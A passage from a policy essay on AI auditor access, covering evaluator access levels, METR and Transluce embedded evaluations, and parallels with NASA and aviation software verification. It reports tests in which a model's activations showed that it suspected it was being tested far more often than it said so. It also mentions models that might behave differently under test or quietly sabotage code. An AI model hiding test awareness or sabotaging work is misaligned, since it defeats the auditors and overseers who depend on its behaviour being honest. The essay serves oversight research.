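| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A small update, or a model with low risk | Best practice |
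| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A large jump in ability | State of the art |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A major leap in ability, or a release that depends on the result | More innovative |

The information gets more detailed at each level. An AL1 evaluator of the medicine model might learn which subjects the company had excluded from the training data. An AL2 evaluator might also learn what proportion of the data could help someone make a poison, and an AL3 evaluator might be able to search the data directly.

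The levels would make negotiations easier, but they don't fit the arrangements of 2026 very well. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR could query models and read their reasoning, which Charnock and colleagues class as black-box access, but it had much more than minimal information about the companies. Its team at Anthropic relied heavily on interviews and records. It would be better to grade access and information separately, as Charnock and colleagues do in their taxonomy before combining them into levels.

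*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026), which also appeared in January, grades the amount of assurance instead. Its four levels run from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Grading assurance has the advantage of starting from what the public wants to know, since an auditor with "white-box access" might still learn very little from it.

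Apollo Research would set a higher minimum for testing whether a model deceives people. In May 2026 it asked for access to raw reasoning, fine-tuning, activations and versions of the model with fewer safeguards, citing Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview. In those tests, the activations showed signs 6.5 per cent of the time that the model suspected a test, but the model mentioned this suspicion only 0.8 per cent of the time. If the activation readings were right, an auditor who could read only the reasoning would have missed most of these cases.

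Apollo Research also proposes a principle of parity, under which outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that they don't need it. This rule makes it hard for a company to claim that a method is useless after relying on it. It also avoids the need for a list of required kinds of access, which would soon be out of date.

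But parity would not have given METR access to the model behind the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had also locked out its own researchers. It could also reward neglect, since a company that never examined its models' activations would have no duty to let anyone else examine them. Parity therefore needs to be combined with a minimum standard, which Apollo Research proposes.

### Close access and independence

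Embedded evaluators have mixed results on NASA's three tests of independence. Most are technically independent because they didn't build the models they examine. Their finances are also fairly separate. Neither METR nor Transluce takes payment from the companies for these assessments, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But both accept free computing power, which would be expensive to replace.

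Managerial independence, which includes choosing what to examine, is the weak point. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant its requests for more access. METR can set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest training run, but OpenAI agreed to open only that run.

An evaluator also has to consider whether the developer will invite it back, which can influence its work even if nobody makes a threat. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce will be negotiating the second assessment while it writes its report on the first. METR has said that it softened some decisions to protect its relationships, and it is probably more willing than most organisations to admit this.

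The Post Office gave Second Sight notice while the firm was asking for documents that the Post Office didn't want to hand over. An AI company that did the same to METR would now attract a lot of bad publicity, which gives METR some protection. But the company would face much less embarrassment if it let a pilot expire and chose a friendlier evaluator next time.

Some of the new terms make this kind of pressure easier to see. Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research explain the conditions and limits of its work. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats this permission as an essential part of the deal. A list of refused requests is more useful than a statement about redactions, because redactions cover only what the evaluator saw.

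Goyal and colleagues describe a range of possible systems, from a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access to many outside auditors with more independence and less access. These approaches can be combined. Outsiders can repeat each other's tests and publish everything they find, and a company can't easily dismiss them all. Embedded evaluators can look at internal models and records that outsiders may never hear about.

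A law like the one Amodei proposed could stop a company from sending its evaluators away. But if the company could choose which evaluators to let in, they would still have a reason to please it.

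## Does the record of government software support access to AI models?

An AI auditor with no legal right to see inside a model can still appeal to precedent. NASA's verifiers read source code and design documents, so it seems odd that people checking a model that gives medical advice should have to judge it by its answers. Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. Government verifiers did better work when they had the developer's artifacts.
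2. A model's internals are as useful to its auditor as code and design documents are to a software verifier.
3. Whatever entitled government verifiers to those artifacts also entitles AI auditors to the internals.

Some engineers like the comparison. IEEE-USA's *Practical Strategies for Regulation and Risk Management from the IEEE1012 Standard* (2023) proposes regulating AI using IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verification and validation whose methods IEEE-USA calls "practical and time-tested". The standard's current edition (IEEE, 2024) covers off-the-shelf products as well as systems under development, which is useful because most organisations will buy AI models rather than commission them.

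Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025), in *When code isn’t law*, are much more doubtful. They argue that nobody can directly analyse, specify or audit a deep-learning system against regulations as people did with earlier technologies, because its behaviour emerges from training rather than design. But they would not wholly discard giving oversight to an expert agency, which has worked in aviation and nuclear power.

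### Did access make the verifiers better?

Both the Space Shuttle's verifiers and Aerospace had the source code when they found serious problems, but no comparable team tried the same job with only the running software. The verifiers' skill and experience could explain some of these results, and so could good management by the developer. A developer that delivers complete documents on time is probably well run in other ways, so its projects may go better regardless of what the verifiers read.

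An experiment could separate these causes. Researchers could plant faults in a program, give some verifiers the code and others only the running program, and count what each group found. If the true rates were 80 per cent with the code and 50 per cent without it, about 40 faults per group would reveal the difference roughly four times out of five. (This treats each fault as an independent trial. A real study would need several teams, because one brilliant verifier could find most of the faults.)

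Artifacts let verifiers answer questions they otherwise couldn't, such as whether the FBI's design document left out part of the code. This part of the premise doesn't need an experiment to support it.

Aviation has a longer record. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that its software met its safety requirements. The usual verification methods are slow and fairly basic: code reviews, automated analysis and testing. Two of the three require the code, which gives some support to the case for access. But the record doesn't show how verification with the code compares to verification without it, because nobody certifies critical flight software just by querying it.

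The aviation record also suggests that code may not be the most important thing to ask for. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the failures of modern aircraft to mistakes in deciding what the software had to do. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a system called MCAS could push the nose down based on a single sensor, and the engineers had not properly addressed the risk that the sensor would fail. Two aircraft crashed. A verifier who compared the code with its requirements might have found that they matched perfectly, so the hazard analysis would have been a better thing to examine.

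In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote to software engineers, Shaw (2026) makes a similar point about checking whether software suits its purpose. Shaw argues that knowing why the software is structured as it is matters much more than knowing how it is structured. Several papers at a 2026 software architecture conference described using AI to reconstruct designs from code. The tools largely recovered the modules and their connections, but largely failed to recover the ideas that had led to them. A verifier who has the code therefore can't count on working out the designers' reasons from it.

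Experiments on lying models now provide more direct evidence than the Shuttle's record about whether activations help to detect lying, though their results were mixed. The government record is more useful on problems that those experiments left out, such as a developer sending an outdated file or an engineer giving a wrong answer.

### Why weights are not source code

Like NASA, aviation regulators require tracing in both directions between requirements and code, at least for the most critical software. Zietsman explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) that under DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B, code that matches no requirement counts against the applicant even if it works correctly.

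Taken literally, that rule would rule out every weight in the medicine model, because nobody wrote a requirement for any of them. No single weight contains the 4-gram limit for paracetamol. Aviation specialists have accepted that this is a problem. Zietsman quotes *CoDANN II* (2021), a report by the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) and the aviation AI company Daedalean, which describes the link between a learned model's requirements and its implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic".

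NASA's verifiers have had similar trouble. Deadrick, the director of NASA's IV&V programme, warned in a 2022 set of slides, *Adaptive IV&V for Increasingly Complex Software Systems*, that spacecraft developers were moving complex behaviour out of code and into data, which is "less readable than code". Deadrick also wrote that the state of the practice for machine learning was still unclear.

The weights are more like a program's executable than its source code. Training produces weights from data and code, much as a compiler produces an executable from source code. A computer can run either, but a person can't learn much by reading them. Using interpretability tools on weights is something like decompiling an executable, but it recovers much less. A decompiler can reconstruct the program's logic, though not the programmer's names and comments, while a sparse autoencoder finds only some of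 the features a model uses, and the auditor has to guess how they fit together.

An executable is still useful because verifiers can run their own tools on it and inject faults. AI auditors can similarly change a model's activations or fine-tune it.

These techniques answer part of Judge and colleagues' objection, because an auditor can learn something from a model's internals without being able to read them. But they support a request to run experiments on the weights, which is different from the request that the comparison with source code suggests. De facto white-box access allows such experiments without the developer handing over a copy of the weights.

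Even then, the weights aren't enough. Casper and colleagues point out that fine-tuning usually depends on code and settings that took weeks or months to get right. An auditor who receives a model without them has to repeat much of that work, and a failed attempt might mean only that the auditor chose bad settings.

### What each artifact corresponds to

If the weights correspond to the executable, most of the other things a verifier uses have counterparts outside the model.

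| What a software verifier uses | Nearest counterpart for an AI model | Kind of access |
|---|---|---|
| Concept documents | Intended and excluded uses, deployment plans | Outside-the-box |
| Requirements | System prompts and written rules for the model's behaviour | Outside-the-box |
| Hazard analysis | The developer's assessments of how the model could cause harm | Outside-the-box |
| Design documents | Model architecture, training methods and the reasons for choosing them | Outside-the-box |
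| Source code | Training data and training code | Outside-the-box |
| Build tools | Training settings and supporting software | Outside-the-box |
| Executable program | Weights | White-box, or black-box if the auditor can only run the model |
| Simulator for injecting faults | Tools for changing activations and fine-tuning | White-box or de facto white-box |
| Test plans and results | Internal tests, including failed ones | Outside-the-box |
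| Defect and change logs | Incident reports, user complaints and version histories | Outside-the-box |
| Engineers' explanations | Interviews with the developer's staff | Outside-the-box |

Only two of the eleven rows involve access to the model itself. Someone else might divide the rows differently, but any sensible division would probably still put most of the material outside the weights.

The source code row is the most debatable, because nobody writes training data the way a programmer writes code. But training data shapes a model's behaviour much as source code shapes a program's. EASA (2026) told aviation regulators in September that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". The development cycle that EASA and Daedalean describe requires engineers to check the data and the learning process as well as the finished model.

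Data can also break ordinary software. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. According to Shaw's paraphrase of the company's initial analysis, CrowdStrike had validated the code in February and released only data that night. NASA already guards against this by requiring its verifiers to check the project's acceptance tests for any data that is sent up to a spacecraft and affects how the software behaves (clause 47).

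Several of these problems are worse for AI models. Aerospace could review every database module in the areas it examined, but nobody can read all the training data of a commercial model.

Staff at AI companies may also know less about their products than conventional programmers do. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of new code at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and quote an OpenAI researcher as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They propose that auditors question staff about selected pieces of work, without letting them use AI to answer, and that the company stop developing anything its own staff can't explain. But even they don't expect staff to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, because the field as a whole doesn't understand them. With conventional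 code, such as the heater software that averages two readings, a verifier can at least assume that a programmer had a reason for the design.

Requirements are often missing altogether. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing AI systems made of several components, found that fewer than 5 per cent of the studies referred to an established standard or certification. It concludes that these audits are closer to evaluations than to formal audits. Laws don't always supply clear requirements either. *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (2025) notes that terms connected with the EU's AI Act, such as "appropriate accuracy", need interpreting for each use. For the medicine model, somebody has to decide how many wrong doses in a million are acceptable before anyone can verify that it is appropriately accurate.

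Zietsman proposes applying aviation's rules to the documents that govern a model, not to the model itself. Suppose the medicine model's system prompt forbids it to recommend more than the maximum daily dose. An auditor can check that the company has a test for this and every other instruction, and that somebody reviews the prompt when the model changes. This seems sensible and doesn't require the weights, but it can't show that the model follows the prompt. To show the size of the problem, Zietsman reports that 37 per cent of AI governance documents fall below a quality threshold. That figure deserves some caution because the threshold is part of the framework he is proposing.

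### Engineers have used parts they couldn't inspect

Some of the engineering record weakens the case for internal access. Engineers have long had to build safety-critical systems with commercial components whose history they didn't know. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends treating AI similarly.

They argue that very high confidence in a system requires a nearly complete understanding of how it works, which they consider infeasible for AI. They therefore recommend that engineers trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that they can verify. In the medicine example, a short conventional program could read each answer before the customer does and block any that gives a daily paracetamol dose above 4 grams. The verifier would need that program's code and some evidence that it recognises doses however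 the model words them, but would have much less need for the model's weights.

Aviation could take a similar approach to approving models whose failure would be a minor problem. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) accepts that nobody can trace a model's weights to requirements as DO-178C demands. But the standard exempts Level D software from its objectives for low-level requirements, so the paper proposes restricting the model to functions at that level instead of trying to interpret its weights.

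Guards work well for doses because a short program can compare two numbers. It is much harder to write a program that detects when a model is giving subtly biased advice or quietly sabotaging the code it writes. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that many guards would need AI, for example to recognise other vehicles on the road, and they look for ways to limit the trust placed in those guards too.

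Their objection is also stronger against certifying a model than against auditing one, because an auditor who can't understand a whole model may still find one dangerous ability by fine-tuning the model. But when a model has a narrow use and a simple program can check its answers, the engineering precedent favours a good guard over access to the weights.

### Three verifiers and one model

The comparison with NASA has a serious weakness when it comes to what a verifier can fairly demand. NASA's verifiers get artifacts because NASA is a customer and puts its demands in the contract, whereas most AI auditors don't work for a customer.

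Suppose three verifiers need much the same evidence to find out whether the medicine model ever recommends dangerous doses for children. One works for a health ministry that is buying the model for a telephone advice line. Another works for a regulator that must license the model before anyone can sell it for medical use. The third works for a university group that the company has invited to test it.

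The ministry can ask for anything it is willing to pay for. Before it signs, it could fairly insist on the company's test results for children's doses, its log of wrong answers, notice of every new version and permission to show all of this to an outside verifier. The ministry can also identify hazards that the company can't identify alone, because it knows that frightened parents will be calling at night. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know where people will use it, so whoever builds the application has to identify the hazards and write the safety requirements.

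But the ministry's verifier would not automatically get the weights under government practice. The company paid to develop the model and sells it to other customers, so under the American rules a government buyer would usually get only the ordinary commercial licence. If AI auditors asked for what government buyers get with a commercial product, many would get less than they are asking for now.

A buyer that leaves access until later can end up in the Space Station's position. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Michigan's unemployment insurance agency depended on its software supplier, FAST Enterprises, for data about an automated system. Although the agency was the customer, it failed to provide that data in a credible, complete and timely form when the state's auditors asked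 for it.

The regulator has no contract and doesn't need one, because its claim to access comes from the law and from the risk to people who never agreed to anything, such as the children whose parents call the line. That risk is the same whoever paid to train the model. Better precedents are aviation licensing and financial audit, where the law makes companies show their accounts to auditors for the benefit of investors who can't inspect them.

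A regulator can fairly demand whatever it needs to decide on the licence, including internal access if nothing less would do. For children's doses, it should probably start with the test results and many queries. If it suspects that the model behaves differently when it detects a test, it has good reason to request access to activations or fine-tuning. EASA suggests that aviation authorities ask what documents, audit access and test evidence they need for "proportionate oversight", which is a better starting point than a fixed list.

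Europe already has a procedure for some disputes of this kind. Kalkar and colleagues describe how researchers who want data from large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act must show that their request is necessary and proportionate. The platform can ask for changes and offer other data. For AI, Kalkar and colleagues would have a neutral authority make the final decision if the two sides can't agree. The medicine company could then offer fine-tuning on its own computers instead of the weights, and the authority would settle any dispute over whether that was good enough.

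These precedents have limits too. Bodkin and colleagues observe that the rules for nuclear operators, drug manufacturers and financial statements concern systems whose principles are well understood. American banking regulators have detailed guidance on checking the statistical models that banks use, but when they revised it in 2026 they excluded generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. Financial audit is a good precedent for requiring a company to give auditors access, but it is no guide to what they should look for in a model's weights.

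Some American states have begun to create legal roles for AI verifiers. According to Kalkar and colleagues, an Illinois law enacted in July 2026 will require large AI developers to have a yearly independent audit covering catastrophic risks, starting in 2028. California passed a law in September that lets organisations earn official status as verifiers but doesn't require developers to hire one. Auditors in Illinois will therefore be closer to the regulator's position than those in California, who may still depend on developers choosing to hire them.

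**The university group** can't demand the weights or anything else, and the company didn't have to invite anyone. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses the term "assurance" for this kind of work because "audit" suggests a review prompted by a law or a failure. AEF-1, a voluntary standard and checklist for outside evaluators, covers access to AI systems, data and documentation, but Bodkin and colleagues note that it doesn't require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system.

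The group has some bargaining power because the company presumably wants to tell hospitals that outsiders have tested its model. If the company plans to say this, the group can fairly insist on enough access to support the claim, or on the right to publish what it asked for and didn't get. The group can also trade one kind of help for another. Goyal and colleagues suggest looking for an "exchange rate" between them, so that a company that refuses to open up its model might provide more data or computing power instead. That trade could benefit the auditor when the goal is to measure how often the model gives a wrong dose.

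Kalkar and colleagues would also let a verifier conclude that there is not enough evidence to reach a judgement, so that a company can't improve its result by withholding material. Any of the three verifiers could use this option, but it would be most valuable to the university group, whose only other response to a refusal is to withdraw.

### Which versions of the argument survive

Even where government verifiers read source code, that isn't a precedent for giving AI auditors a model's weights, because weights aren't much like source code. The usual rules on commercial software would also often leave a government buyer without the source code. There may still be good reasons to give auditors the weights, but they have to come from evidence about AI models.

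A more modest version of the argument is stronger. Verifiers have always wanted to run a system themselves and interfere with it in controlled ways, as the Artemis team does with its simulator. This gives only moderate support for letting AI auditors fine-tune models and alter their activations on the developer's computers, because the effect of changing an activation is harder to interpret than the effect of feeding a program a false temperature.

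The comparison with government software is strongest for outside-the-box access. An AI company's test results, incident reports and version histories are the same kinds of record that government verifiers use, and they can arrive late, incomplete or wrong for the same reasons. An auditor can see that a company has left its failed tests out of a report without a theory of neural networks. The government cases clearly show which questions go unanswered without better records, but not how much harm those records would prevent.

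This doesn't give every auditor a right to those records. A government buyer can follow NASA's example if it negotiates access before signing the contract. A regulator has a stronger claim to whatever records the risk justifies, though the precedent for that claim comes more from aviation and finance than from IV&V. A volunteer auditor can request the same material as NASA but can't require the developer to provide it.
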